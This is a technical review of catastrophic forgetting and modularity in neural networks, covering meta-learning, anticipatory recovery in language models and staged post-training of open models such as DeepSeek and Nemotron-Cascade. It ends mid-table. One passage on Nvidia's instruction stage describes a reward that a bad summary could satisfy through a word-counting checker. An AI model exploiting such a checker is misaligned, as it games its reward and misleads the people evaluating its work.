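In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested the conjecture on small networks that learned to separate one pair of image classes and then another. Forgetting of the first pair almost exactly matched the difference in loss on that pair between the two training orders. Kwapong notes that this is nearly true by construction, since a network that learns a task last ends near its best performance on it. The harder test was to predict forgetting from the bracket during the first 5% of training on the second task, using only a stored summary of the first task.

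The results depended on how the network had learned and forgotten:

| Networks tested | Lie bracket | Penalty of Kirkpatrick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First task well learned, slow forgetting | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.33 to 0.58 |
| First task well learned, fast forgetting | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.84 |
| First task half learned, slow forgetting | −0.12 | 0.22 |

The numbers are rank correlations with forgetting, where 1 means a perfect ranking. When forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved so far that the stored summary no longer described the first task's loss. In the half-learned case, the first task still had a large gradient, and this first-order effect accounted for much of the increase in its loss.

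When task A is well learned, **a** is close to zero, so the bracket reduces to −H(A)**b**. This term reflects how sharply A's loss curves in the direction that B pushes the weights, so it makes sense that the bracket predicts slow forgetting. But η²H(B)**a**, the term that A contributes to B's training, is also close to zero. In a single pass, the second-order effect therefore fades when A has been learned and needs protection from forgetting.

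### Training a network to forget less

Gradient descent can respond to forgetting if an outer loop makes forgetting part of the loss. *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning* (Javed and White, 2019) uses an inner loop to train the last two layers of an image network on examples that arrive in sequence, while the six earlier layers stay fixed. The outer loop then measures the error on a wider set of examples and backpropagates this error through the inner learning steps. If a step damaged earlier learning, the outer loop can adjust the early layers so that similar steps do less damage next time.

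The trained system then learned 50 unfamiliar handwritten characters, one after another, and recognized 64.7% of new images of them. A network with early layers pretrained in the ordinary way recognized 21.2%. Some of this gap comes from better features, because the two reached 75.1% and 54.3% when the examples came in shuffled order. But sequential learning reduced the trained system's accuracy by about a seventh and the pretrained network's by about three fifths.

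Sparse activity appeared even though the objective included no term for it. On average, 3.8% of the units in the last fixed layer were active for a given image, compared with 38% after ordinary pretraining, and every unit responded to at least one image. French had tried to impose something close to this in 1991 by sharpening a few units for each input. When Javed and White used an explicit penalty to get similar sparsity, 14% of the units never responded. Learning only a good set of starting weights, with no fixed layers, did not prevent forgetting.

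The gate that Beaulieu and colleagues trained with a similar outer loop also produced sparse activity with no idle units, and it made the characters easier to tell apart. A classifier that compared each image with its nearest neighbors identified 57% of images from the features before gating and 81.1% after. But the designers had built the gate into the network and decided which layers would stop learning. When they let the whole classifying network keep changing during the test, accuracy on 600 characters fell from 63.8% to 31.5%. Unfreezing the last fixed layer of Javed and White's system brought its accuracy below 1%. Much of the resistance to forgetting therefore depended on the designers' division between fixed and changeable layers.

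von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning where to learn*, left more of this division to training. They gave each weight a switch that either lets it change in the inner loop or freezes it. The outer loop sets the switch by multiplying the weight's inner gradient by its outer gradient. If the two tend to have opposite signs, changes that help with the current data harm performance more broadly, and the switch turns off. This is the inner product from the definition of interference, taken one weight at a time.

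In the sequential experiments, a small network learned to recognize digits that were rotated or scrambled differently in each task, without being told which task it was on. A replay buffer supplied old examples for the outer loss. On the longest series of scrambled digits, the system ended with 50.8% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 32.6% for plain training.

More weights were frozen when tasks interfered more. The share of frozen weights grew as tasks accumulated, especially near the output. A related version of the method learned a separate learning rate for each weight. When the network went over each task ten times, this version stopped freezing more weights partway through a task and started again when the task changed. As networks got larger, freezing decreased and eventually disappeared, while accuracy on old tasks improved. Von Oswald and colleagues take this to mean that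 the tasks no longer interfered enough to make freezing useful.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that gradient descent can build a response to interference, and that a network with spare capacity may not need one. The switches separate the weights that can change from those that can't, but they don't give each task its own group of weights. Sparse activity doesn't prove that such groups exist either, because the sets of active units can overlap. All three systems also used an outer loss that covers more than the current task, which a network trained on one task after another with an ordinary loss doesn't have.

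### Recovery before a document returns

Language models can also develop a surprising response to recurrence without any outer loop. *Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 100 news articles, one at a time. The model took ten gradient steps on each article and went through all 100 in the same order five times. No two articles appeared together in its input.

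During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as expected while the model trained on others, but it peaked around the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article was due again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten since last training on it. The other articles showed the same pattern. When the experimenters shuffled the order on every pass, the recovery disappeared and the loss kept rising until the article returned.

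The effect was much stronger at 410 million parameters than at 160 million, and stronger still in larger models. Pretraining strengthened it but wasn't necessary. In models trained from scratch, noticeable recovery required a width of at least 512 and at least eight transformer blocks (the repeated groups of layers in such models). Freezing early blocks weakened the effect, and more gradient steps on each article generally strengthened it. Some image networks also showed the effect.

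When a model trains on the same articles in a repeating order, its loss on an article can fall just before that article returns, even if the model doesn't predict which one comes next. Yang, Jones and colleagues found that training on one article lowered the loss on its neighbors in the sequence, almost as much for those before it as for those after it. As the cycle repeated, the weights began to follow a spiral, with one turn per pass. Toward the end of each turn, they moved back near where they had been when the model last learned the upcoming article, so the loss on that article fell.

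A toy model with two sets of weights reproduces the pattern. The fast weights adapt completely to the current task, while the slow weights gradually change how the network represents all the tasks. Each update to the slow weights moves the current task's representation toward the solution the fast weights found for the previous task. Over many cycles, the task representations form a circle that matches the training order. The toy model doesn't explain why the effect is strongest in language models.

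Gradient descent can thus organize a network around its training schedule, and the model also forgot less as the cycles continued. But the recovery comes from a form of sharing, in which training on one article comes to help with neighboring ones, whereas modules for separate articles would keep training on one from affecting the next. This organization also depends on the tasks coming back, as did the goal switching that produced modules in evolved circuits.

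## Do trained networks become more modular when tasks come in sequence?

Several experiments have measured modularity in networks that learned many tasks by gradient descent. Some networks became more modular when they learned more tasks or when their goals kept changing, but no experiment has clearly shown that forgetting caused the increase. In most of the experiments, either old tasks kept returning throughout training, or something else that raises modularity changed along with the task schedule.

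### Small networks and growing networks

In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained recurrent networks on sets of up to 20 short cognitive tasks, such as pointing toward a stimulus or picking the stronger of two. They calculated the modularity score Q from the sizes of the recurrent weights. Q rose with the number of tasks in networks of 16 or 25 units, but had no clear relation to it in networks of 32 or 64. Among the 16-unit networks, those trained on only three tasks had a much lower Q than the others.

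Wu and Gu interpret modularity as an adaptation that lets a small network handle many tasks. But average performance fell at the same small sizes where Q began to depend on the number of tasks. Modules may have been the best solution available to a small network, or Q may simply rise when a network runs out of capacity.

The tasks also didn't come in sequence. Each batch of training examples came from one randomly chosen task, so every task's loss kept correcting the weights until the end of training. As the three-weight network showed, training on several losses together can separate tasks without any forgetting.

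In a second experiment, Wu and Gu started with 84 unconnected units and added ten connections every 500 batches until there were 800, about 11% of those possible. Other networks had all 800 from the start. The growing networks became more modular whether the new connections favored nearby units, were random, or mixed the two rules. The tasks were again sampled at random, so this is evidence about the effect of growth, not task order.

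Differences in training time may explain part of the effect. The first connections trained for about 40,000 batches and the last for about 500. If the early weights ended up much larger, Q would depend mostly on a small part of the wiring, and sparse wiring tends to have a higher Q.

A 2025 preprint, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, comes closer to a direct test. It compares recurrent networks that learned a single task, several tasks at once, or several tasks one after another. Networks that learned several tasks were more modular than those that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Incremental training produced the most modular networks, and they kept performing well after selective pruning of their connections.

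This is the most direct support so far for the idea that training on a sequence of tasks makes networks modular, but the abstract gives the ranking without figures and doesn't specify whether old tasks stayed in the training mix when new ones were introduced. If they stayed, the networks had little chance to forget, and the modules may come from learning a few tasks first and fitting the others around them. If the old tasks were dropped, the gradients contained no information about them, so ordinary gradient descent couldn't have formed modules to protect them.

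The ranking therefore doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting in either case. A better comparison would keep the order of the tasks and the total practice on each fixed, and vary only how long the network goes without training on an old task before training on it again.

### Switching goals on photographs

*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) applies modularly varying goals to an image network. The network received 50,000 small color photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. After every epoch, or pass through the photographs, its goal switched between deciding whether a photograph showed an airplane and deciding whether it showed a truck.

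To calculate Q, the experimenters treated each channel in the network's convolutional layers as a node, and used the variance of the filter weights between two channels as the strength of their link. They used the same method on networks trained in other ways:

| Training | Q |
|---|---|
| None (average of ten random networks) | 0.1424 |
| One goal | 0.1865 |
| Truck for 100 epochs, then airplane for 600 | 0.1933 |
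| One goal, weights shrunk | 0.1995 |
| Goal switched every epoch, weights shrunk | 0.2041 |
| One goal, lower learning rate | 0.2339 |
| One goal, lower learning rate, weights shrunk | 0.2694 |

The main comparison is 0.2041 with switching goals against 0.1865 with a fixed goal. But switching was not the only difference between the networks, because the experimenters also multiplied all the switching network's filter weights by 0.99 each time the goal changed.

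Shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't immediately change Q, which depends only on each link's share of the total weight. Over many epochs, though, training rebuilds the weights the task requires, while the others fade. A weight that was never rebuilt would fall to about 0.2% of its original size after 600 epochs. The shrinking therefore works much like the connection cost that produced modules in the evolved networks under a single unchanging goal.

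Shrinking alone raised Q by 0.0130, about three quarters of the 0.0176 gap between switching and a fixed goal. That leaves 0.0046 for the switching itself. Lowering the learning rate from 0.07 to 0.01 with a fixed goal had an effect about ten times as large. Apart from the random networks, each figure comes from a single trained network, so 0.0046 could easily be chance. (The switching network used a learning rate of 0.1. If lower rates generally raise Q, this difference favored the fixed goal.)

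The third row of the table, with one change of task and no shrinking, is closest to ordinary sequential learning. Its Q is 0.0068 higher than with one goal, which the experimenters regard as close to the original result.

An experiment with two, four, six or eight goals gives somewhat better evidence that switching between goals makes networks more modular. Q tended to rise with the number of goals, and here the method included shrinking at every number. However, the experimenters didn't train a network on all eight goals together, so the rise may come from having more goals to learn rather than from switching between them.

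The experiment also provides little evidence about whether networks keep old knowledge. Both goals used the same two outputs, and nothing in the input indicated which goal applied. A photograph of an airplane should get a yes under one goal and a no under the other, so no network could satisfy both. Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits had the same limitation. The experimenters instead measured how quickly the networks learned a new goal, such as recognizing cats. The switching network learned faster than the one with a fixed goal, and as it learned, the weights inside its modules changed less than those between them.

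They then tried to produce this structure directly. Every ten epochs they searched a network for modules, and after every epoch they shrank only the weights between modules. With a single goal, Q reached 0.5506. The network learned new goals faster than an ordinary one, but not as fast as the network that had switched goals.

### Specialized units without a sequence

Wu and Gu took their tasks from a 2019 experiment that also looked at what the units in such networks do. The experimenters trained recurrent networks of 256 units on all 20 tasks in random order. For each unit and each task, they measured how much the unit's activity varied across stimuli. A unit whose activity varies in only one task is specialized for that task.

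In the network they studied most closely, the units formed about 15 clusters. The clusters mostly matched processes shared by several tasks rather than single tasks. One was used in tasks that required a response in the opposite direction to the stimulus. Another was used both for comparing two stimuli shown together and for comparing two separated by a delay.

The division was clearest in a pair of tasks with two streams of input, where the network had to use one stream and ignore the other. One group of units was active mainly in the first task, another mainly in the second, and a third in both. Silencing the first group made the network fail the first task but left performance on the second intact. Silencing the third group damaged performance on all the decision tasks. This functional modularity arose in networks that kept training on every task until the end.

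The experimenters then varied the settings across 256 networks. The activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its activity, mattered most. With functions that are never negative and can grow without limit, more than 80% of networks formed more than five clusters. With tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a version of tanh cut off at zero, about 80% formed only two, the minimum the method allowed. Penalties on weights or activity had much less effect.

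Tasks can be at least partly separate in a network even if it has no specialized units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on 11 of these tasks and tried to separate two that have little in common: responding away from a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They looked for two sets of directions in the network's activity, each sufficient for one task. Then they set the activity along one set to zero at every time step and checked which task the network did worse on.

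Saha and colleagues' score is high when each removal harms only its own task. Tanh networks scored 0.00 when they removed the units most closely tied to each task, 0.37 when they removed perpendicular sets of directions, and 0.47 when they allowed the directions to be at other angles. Networks with the non-saturating softplus function already scored 0.59 with units removed, and 0.73 with perpendicular directions removed. The tanh networks therefore kept the tasks partly apart in subspaces, though less completely than the softplus networks did. Q and counts of specialized units would both miss this kind of separation, so they could also miss it in networks that learn tasks in sequence.

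Modularity can rise even when a network learns only one task. In *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023) trained 120 networks to report whether the current pattern matched the one five steps earlier. The networks' connections also changed by a Hebbian rule as patterns arrived. The study defined a module as a group of units whose activity rose and fell together, regardless of how they were connected.

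Both modularity and accuracy increased over 1,000 epochs. But when Gu and colleagues compared networks at the same point in training, the more modular ones were more accurate early on and less accurate later. This suggests that modularity and accuracy rose together because both increase with training, and that strong modules may eventually limit what a network can represent. The task is called "continual" because it keeps presenting patterns, but it includes no second task that could interfere with the first.

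### Learning in turn with protection

In the 2019 study, researchers also trained networks on seven of the tasks in blocks. During each block, they penalized changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks, much as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did. They had to make the decisions easier so the networks could learn this way. They then examined the two tasks with competing streams of input.

Without the penalty, the units again fell into three groups, with many specialized for one task or the other. With the penalty, most units were mixed, meaning they took part about equally in both tasks, and only a few were specialized. This is the opposite of what we would expect if protecting old knowledge made networks divide their units between tasks. Neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys trained on similar tasks were also mostly mixed.

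The result doesn't refute the claim, because the network learned the two tasks together in the same block, so neither was an old task when it learned the other. They differed from the jointly trained tasks only in what came before them. By the time the network reached them, the penalty was holding many weights in place. Networks in which some weights could not change at all gave similar results. A network with little freedom to rewire probably has to perform new tasks with units that already serve others.

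Duncker, Driscoll and colleagues (2020), in *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning*, compared tasks that came one after another. In two tasks the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and in two others in the opposite direction. In one task of each kind, the network had to remember the stimulus for a period after it disappeared.

Their learning rule protects directions rather than individual weights. It replaces the usual weight change with

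ΔW ∝ P(out) G P(in)

where G is the usual change. P(in) nearly removes the part of G that would respond to activity from old tasks, and P(out) nearly removes the part that would write into directions those tasks already use. The network can still reuse an old subspace if the new task needs the same processing there.

Duncker and colleagues trained networks on four tasks in sequence. With ordinary gradient descent, the networks soon lost a task after training on one with the opposite rule. With their new learning rule, the networks kept all four. Tasks with the same rule shared subspaces, and learning one sped up learning the other. Tasks with opposite rules used nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the researchers instead trained networks on all four tasks at once, opposite tasks shared more of the activity that produced the response, and performance was slightly better.

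Sequential training led to more separation than joint training in this experiment, but the learning rule was designed to produce that separation. Duncker and colleagues saw no reason to expect this organization to emerge without a constraint on learning or on the connections. Their result is compatible with the mixed units in the 2019 experiment, since perpendicular subspaces can involve the same units.

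*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) compares sequential and interleaved training using synergy, the information that several units carry together and none carries alone. For pairs of tasks with conflicting demands, synergy was higher after interleaved training. For compatible pairs, the schedule made no significant difference.

A network trained on conflicting tasks in sequence can forget the first, so comparing it with an interleaved network may mean comparing a network that performs one task with one that performs two. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that learning conflicting tasks in turn leaves each one in more separate units. The interleaved networks solved both tasks, so comparing them with each other avoids this problem. Among them, synergy was higher for conflicting pairs of tasks than for compatible ones,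 which suggests that conflict made the networks rely more on combinations of units.

### Scarce capacity

Wu and Gu found that modularity depended on the number of tasks only in small networks. Béna and Goodman (2024), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that scarcity also affects what modules do. They built networks from two equal groups of recurrent units, with every possible connection inside each group and a fraction p of those possible between the groups. For such a network,

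Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

so Q is 0 when the groups are fully connected to each other, about 0.41 when p is 0.1, and close to 0.5 when a single connection runs each way.

The networks saw two handwritten digits and had to name one of them. Which one depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even. An efficient solution is for each group of neurons to recognize one digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd. Béna and Goodman measured each group's specialization by how much more closely its activity was tied to one digit than to the other.

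Strongly modular wiring was not enough to make the groups specialize. In some networks, both groups processed both digits despite having few connections between them. Specialization appeared mainly when units or connections were scarce, and only when the two inputs had meaningfully separable features. It also changed from moment to moment as information passed between the groups.

This weakens the case that the modules in the earlier results served different tasks. Wu and Gu's small networks and the image network that switched goals both had a higher Q, but the reports of these experiments don't describe removing a module to see which tasks it served.

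Networks don't always need scarce resources to form specialized clusters, either. The 2019 networks formed them with 128 to 512 units, and their units became less specialized when a penalty left fewer weights free to change. A shortage of units may therefore have a different effect from a shortage of adjustable weights.

### Separable tasks

Dividing the work also requires parts of the task that can vary separately. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when this favors specialized units in a simple linear network that reconstructs its inputs with nonnegative activity and as little energy as possible. Units specialize if the extreme values of the variables the network represents occur in every combination, however rarely, even if the variables aren't statistically independent.

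Suppose that two variables, x and y, each range from −1 to 1 and average 0. If one unit carries only x and another carries only y, each must add an offset of 1 to avoid negative activity. If energy is the average squared activity, the two offsets add 1² + 1² = 2 to the total energy.

Two mixed units, (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, can carry the same information as two separate units for x and y. The two designs differ only in the energy their offsets add. If x and y can both be extreme at once, each mixed unit needs an offset of √2, which adds 4 in total, and separate units use less energy. If |x| + |y| never exceeds 1, each mixed unit needs an offset of only 1/√2, which adds 1 in total, and mixed units use less energy.

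Dorrell and colleagues tested predictions from this theory in nonlinear networks, including recurrent ones. In the theory, the best arrangement depends on which combinations the data contain, not on their order. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a sequence of tasks to produce modules when the same data in shuffled order would not.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* also linked clusters to non-negative activity. When activity had to be positive, clusters of units carried out processes that several tasks shared. But non-negative activity can't be sufficient to produce many clusters, because the tanh function cut off at zero, which is never negative, rarely did so in the 2019 experiment.

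The form of the input can affect modularity as much as the tasks do. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) trained networks on tasks where the right response to a stimulus depends on the context. Specialized groups of units emerged only when the input had few dimensions, and they didn't require constraints on the wiring. This is probably because a high-dimensional input already contains combinations of stimulus and context, so the network can read out an answer without building new features, much as lazy networks do.

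An earlier version of the work, *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, also examined how trained networks learn a new context. Modular networks learned it quickly if it was related to the old ones, while less structured networks were faster at learning unrelated contexts. Modules that form for reasons other than sequential training may therefore help or hinder a network when tasks come in sequence.

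### A cost on weights or activity

Energy use makes separate units worthwhile in Dorrell and colleagues' theory, and weight shrinking accounted for most of the extra modularity in the image network. The kind of penalty matters, though. *Growing Brains* (2023) describes recurrent networks that learned 20 cognitive tasks. Each unit had a position in space, and training penalized the length of connections. Units with similar functions ended up close together. An ordinary penalty on weight size made the networks sparse but didn't produce these spatial groups, which fits the weak effect of such penalties in the 2019 experiment.

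Béna and Goodman note that networks trained to minimize connection costs become modular, but only with an added penalty or optimization technique. They consider it an open question whether modules can emerge from simpler, more natural principles.

When tasks come in sequence, a penalty on weights can also erase a module. In the experiment with photographs, each of the two goals returned every second epoch, so training could rebuild any weights that had shrunk in between. If a network trains only on task B for a long time, training does not rebuild the weights that serve only task A. If those weights also shrank by 1% per epoch, they would lose almost two thirds of their size in 100 epochs, even if task B never interfered with them.

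## How are frontier models trained in stages, and how do developers limit forgetting?

Developers train frontier language models in many stages and limit forgetting mainly by not keeping the stages completely separate. They mix old kinds of data into new stages, or train copies of a model on different skills and then teach all the skills to one model together. Released models have usually forgotten fairly little. But when experimenters train one skill after another without these precautions, a later stage can erase almost everything an earlier one added.

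OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their models, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models. Anyone can download these, and their developers often describe the training in some detail. Training at the closed laboratories is unlikely to be simpler. Lambert says in *Q&A 3*, part of an online course on the subject, that post-training in industry (everything from supervised fine-tuning onward) has a "shocking number of stages", which fork and merge as well as follow one another.

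### From pretraining to a finished model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a recent example of training in stages. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, then made specialists by training copies of it further, each on a single domain such as math, coding, working as an agent or following instructions. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Finally, a single model learned from all the specialists. DeepSeek estimated that this model was three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning.

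*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an earlier DeepSeek model, gives more detail about the middle of the sequence. DeepSeek modified an existing model's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, so that each token would use only 2,048 selected tokens. It first trained only the new component that selects tokens, for 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens), with the rest of the model frozen. It then trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps (943.7 billion tokens). Both stages used the same mix of data as the stage before them, so the model had to adapt to a new mechanism but not to new material. Its benchmark scores hardly changed. Post-training then used more than 10% as much computation as pretraining.

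We could measure how sequential a recipe is by counting how many times the final model's weights are trained on new data or a new objective during post-training. This happens once in DeepSeek's outline of V4, because the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are applied to the specialist models instead. It happens twice in V3.2, which learns from examples written by specialists and then goes through one stage of reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer sequence at Nvidia. An 8-billion-parameter model had two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning in five domains. Some domains took several rounds, so the model went through eleven consecutive rounds of reinforcement learning.

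### Mid-training and replay

During mid-training, developers mix specialized data such as code, math and instructions into the general text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, cite models in which this phase takes up between 2% and 20% of training. They think it forms a bridge between pretraining and post-training, because a model already trained on some code changes less when it later trains on code alone.

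They support this with an upper limit on forgetting. Let A be the general text and B the fine-tuning task, with gradients **a** and **b** and learning rate η as before. If the learning rate is small enough,

rise in A's loss ≤ −η Σ (**a** · **b**) + Lη (B's starting loss − B's lowest possible loss)

where the sum runs over the fine-tuning steps and L is the greatest curvature of A's loss. The first term is the familiar clash of gradients. The second term shrinks when the model has less left to learn about B, which is what mid-training on similar data achieves.

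Liu and her coauthors tested the idea on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on 128 billion tokens, fine-tuned it on a small dataset, and then measured forgetting as the loss on ordinary web text. These are the results for a 160-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Python code:

| Data before fine-tuning | Loss on Python | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
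| Web text with 20% code | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| Web text, then only code | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The mixed model did best on both counts. It had seen only about half as much code as the model that switched to code completely (roughly 23 billion tokens against 45 billion). But the mixing started after 12.6 billion tokens and the complete switch after 83 billion, so the comparison varies the timing as well as the mix. Timing matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues made code 80% of the data, the model learned Python best if the code came early, but if the code came late, it did worse than with 10% code.

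The benefit was also domain-specific. In the 1-billion-parameter model, adding code helped with Python but not with general questions, and adding math reduced forgetting most when the fine-tuning task was math.

Developers also use replay. In its second round of fine-tuning, Nvidia reused the general material from the first round alongside new math, science and code. It also used replay within a single domain. During reinforcement learning on math, it dropped problems that the model always solved, but gave each one a 1% chance of returning in case the model forgot how to solve it.

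Both methods train on several tasks in the same stage, the condition under which gradient descent separated conflicting tasks in the three-weight network. But mid-training reduces forgetting by making the two stages more alike, which reduces the pressure to separate them.

### One domain after another

Nvidia's model is the best-documented case of reinforcement learning in strict sequence. The first stage rewarded answers that people would prefer. The next rewarded following exact instructions, such as a word limit, and the last three covered math, competitive programming and repairing software. Wang, Lee and colleagues tested the model after every stage:

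| Test | Fine-tuning | Preferences | Instructions | Math | Programming | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| Chat quality (ArenaHard) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Math (AIME 2025) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
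| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

Each skill declined very little after the stage that trained it. By the end, chat quality had dropped 2.2 points, math 1.8, programming 0.4 and instruction following 0.2. The stages were not trivially short. The preference stage lasted about 800 steps and the instruction stage about 3,000, with eight answers to each of 128 prompts at every step.

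The Nvidia team offers several explanations. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on its own answers, so old behaviors keep appearing as long as they earn a reward. Supervised fine-tuning instead pushes the model toward fixed answers. Different domains also tend to reward the same qualities, such as correctness and concision. The team also kept the prompts in different stages distinct and trained general skills before specialized ones.

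The first explanation seems weak, because a model that practices only on programming problems samples only its own answers to those problems, so training still provides no information about whether its chat answers are getting worse. Another likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning had already covered all these domains together. The later stages sharpened skills the model already had, which probably causes less forgetting than learning each skill from nothing in sequence.

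The large exception in the table is the instruction score, which fell from 70.8 to 50.1 after training on human preferences. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that resembled those in the test and to a reward for qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. The next stage repaired the damage, but early versions of it made chat quality worse, because a bad summary can get full marks from a checker that only counts words. The team fixed this in the 8-billion-parameter model by limiting instruction training to the mode where the model answers without reasoning first. Running the two stages in the opposite order worked much worse.

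Some of the low forgetting therefore comes from trial and error. In another early run, the team left math prompts in the preference stage and lost about 2% on the math test, so it removed the prompts.

### Mixing and merging

DeepSeek chose the opposite design for V3.2. It trained specialists in six domains, including math, programming and searching the web as an agent, and had them write training examples for the final model. A model trained on these examples was slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's domain. DeepSeek then closed the gap with a single stage of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. It says merging these into one stage avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training, but gives no measurement with this claim.

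*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares mixed training with separate training across five domains. The researchers first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 14 million examples covering most of the domains. Starting from that model, they trained five specialists with 400 steps of reinforcement learning each and combined them into one model. They also trained a single model on all five domains together for 1,000 steps.

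Averaged over nine benchmarks, the combined model scored slightly higher than the mixed one (61.6 versus 61.2), but mixed training used only 58.3% as many GPU hours. When the specialists were stopped at 200 steps to make the compute budgets similar, mixed training led by about four points.

Each of the five specialists was tested on nine benchmarks, and only three of the 45 scores were lower than before reinforcement learning, none by more than 0.8 points. The math specialist got better at science and programming, and the instruction specialist got better at math. The domains hardly interfered with each other in this experiment, so there was little interference for separate training to prevent.

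The two main ways to combine specialists are weight merging and distillation. Weight merging calculates the final weights directly from those of the specialists. In this comparison, a plain average scored 53.7, while methods that handle conflicting changes more carefully reached about 61. In distillation, one model learns from the outputs of others.

The version now popular among developers is on-policy distillation with several teachers. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that domain gives its own probability for each token the student could have chosen. Training then reduces

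Σ s log(s/t)

where s is the student's probability for a token, t is the teacher's, and the sum covers the possible next tokens. The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

The formula has a weakness when several continuations are equally good. Suppose the teacher gives two options a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The penalty is about 0.69, and it would barely rise if the student dropped the second option completely. The reversed formula, Σ t log(t/s), would give a penalty of about 2.76, which would keep growing as the student's probability for the second option fell. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, attribute the collapse of their distillation runs on search tasks to this weakness, because there are often several reasonable queries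 to try next. They added the reversed penalty at points where the teacher was uncertain.

DeepSeek moved toward this method in V4, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning of V3.2 with distillation from specialists. Lambert describes training specialists in parallel and distilling them into one student as the emerging recipe, and says the field has not accepted Nvidia's purely sequential approach as the state of the art.

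Nvidia has also moved in this direction. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) still train on domains in sequence and still describe this as remarkably resistant to forgetting. But they now save the best intermediate model for each domain and use these models as teachers to recover scores that fell during training. They also train on some groups of tasks jointly when the tasks interfere little with each other and take about the same time to check.

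### How much released models forget

Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some facts while gaining others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to individual questions before and after a stage of training, across nearly 30 pairs of models. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the stage and incorrectly after.

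On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses would inflate this count. If each question has k options and the model's accuracy is p before training and q after, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by guessing alone is

(1 − p)/(k − 1) × (1 − q)

Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, but 12% of its answers change from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 3% of answers changing from right to wrong (the 10% guessed correctly before × the 30% wrong after), so the model forgot the answers to 9% of the questions.

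Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. Most of what they found was low or moderate:

- Further pretraining on code or math caused low to moderate forgetting, spread across many subjects, with few gains outside the new domain.
- Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge. The models gained most in math.
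- Teaching a base model to reason caused little forgetting overall, although losses were moderate in general knowledge and high in culture. Gains in math and logic were large.
- Reasoning training on a model that could already follow instructions did little harm with small datasets. With large ones the results varied, and models trained only on code forgot a lot.

Larger models generally forgot less. Merging didn't reliably help, though each merge combined only two models. In one case, mixing even a small share of the original model back in caused a severe drop in performance.

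Some of this forgetting probably reflects answer format and chance rather than lost knowledge. Some models trained on code put their answers to ordinary questions inside a program, and others ignored the instruction to reply with a letter. The correction for guessing also assumes that a model either answers a question correctly every time or picks at random. A model that gets a question right four times out of five would go from right to wrong in 16% of before-and-after comparisons even if training hadn't changed it.

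Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting than earlier research on continual learning had led them to expect. A likely reason is that they studied widely used models, whose developers had already adjusted the data and settings and had probably thrown away the versions that forgot too much.

### Four skills in a row

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested training with fewer precautions. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter base model in four stages, first on math, then on answering questions with a search tool, then on customer service for an online shop using up to fifteen tools, and finally on following exact instructions. The two stages with tools began with supervised fine-tuning because the base model could not call tools.

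| After training on | Math | Search | Shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
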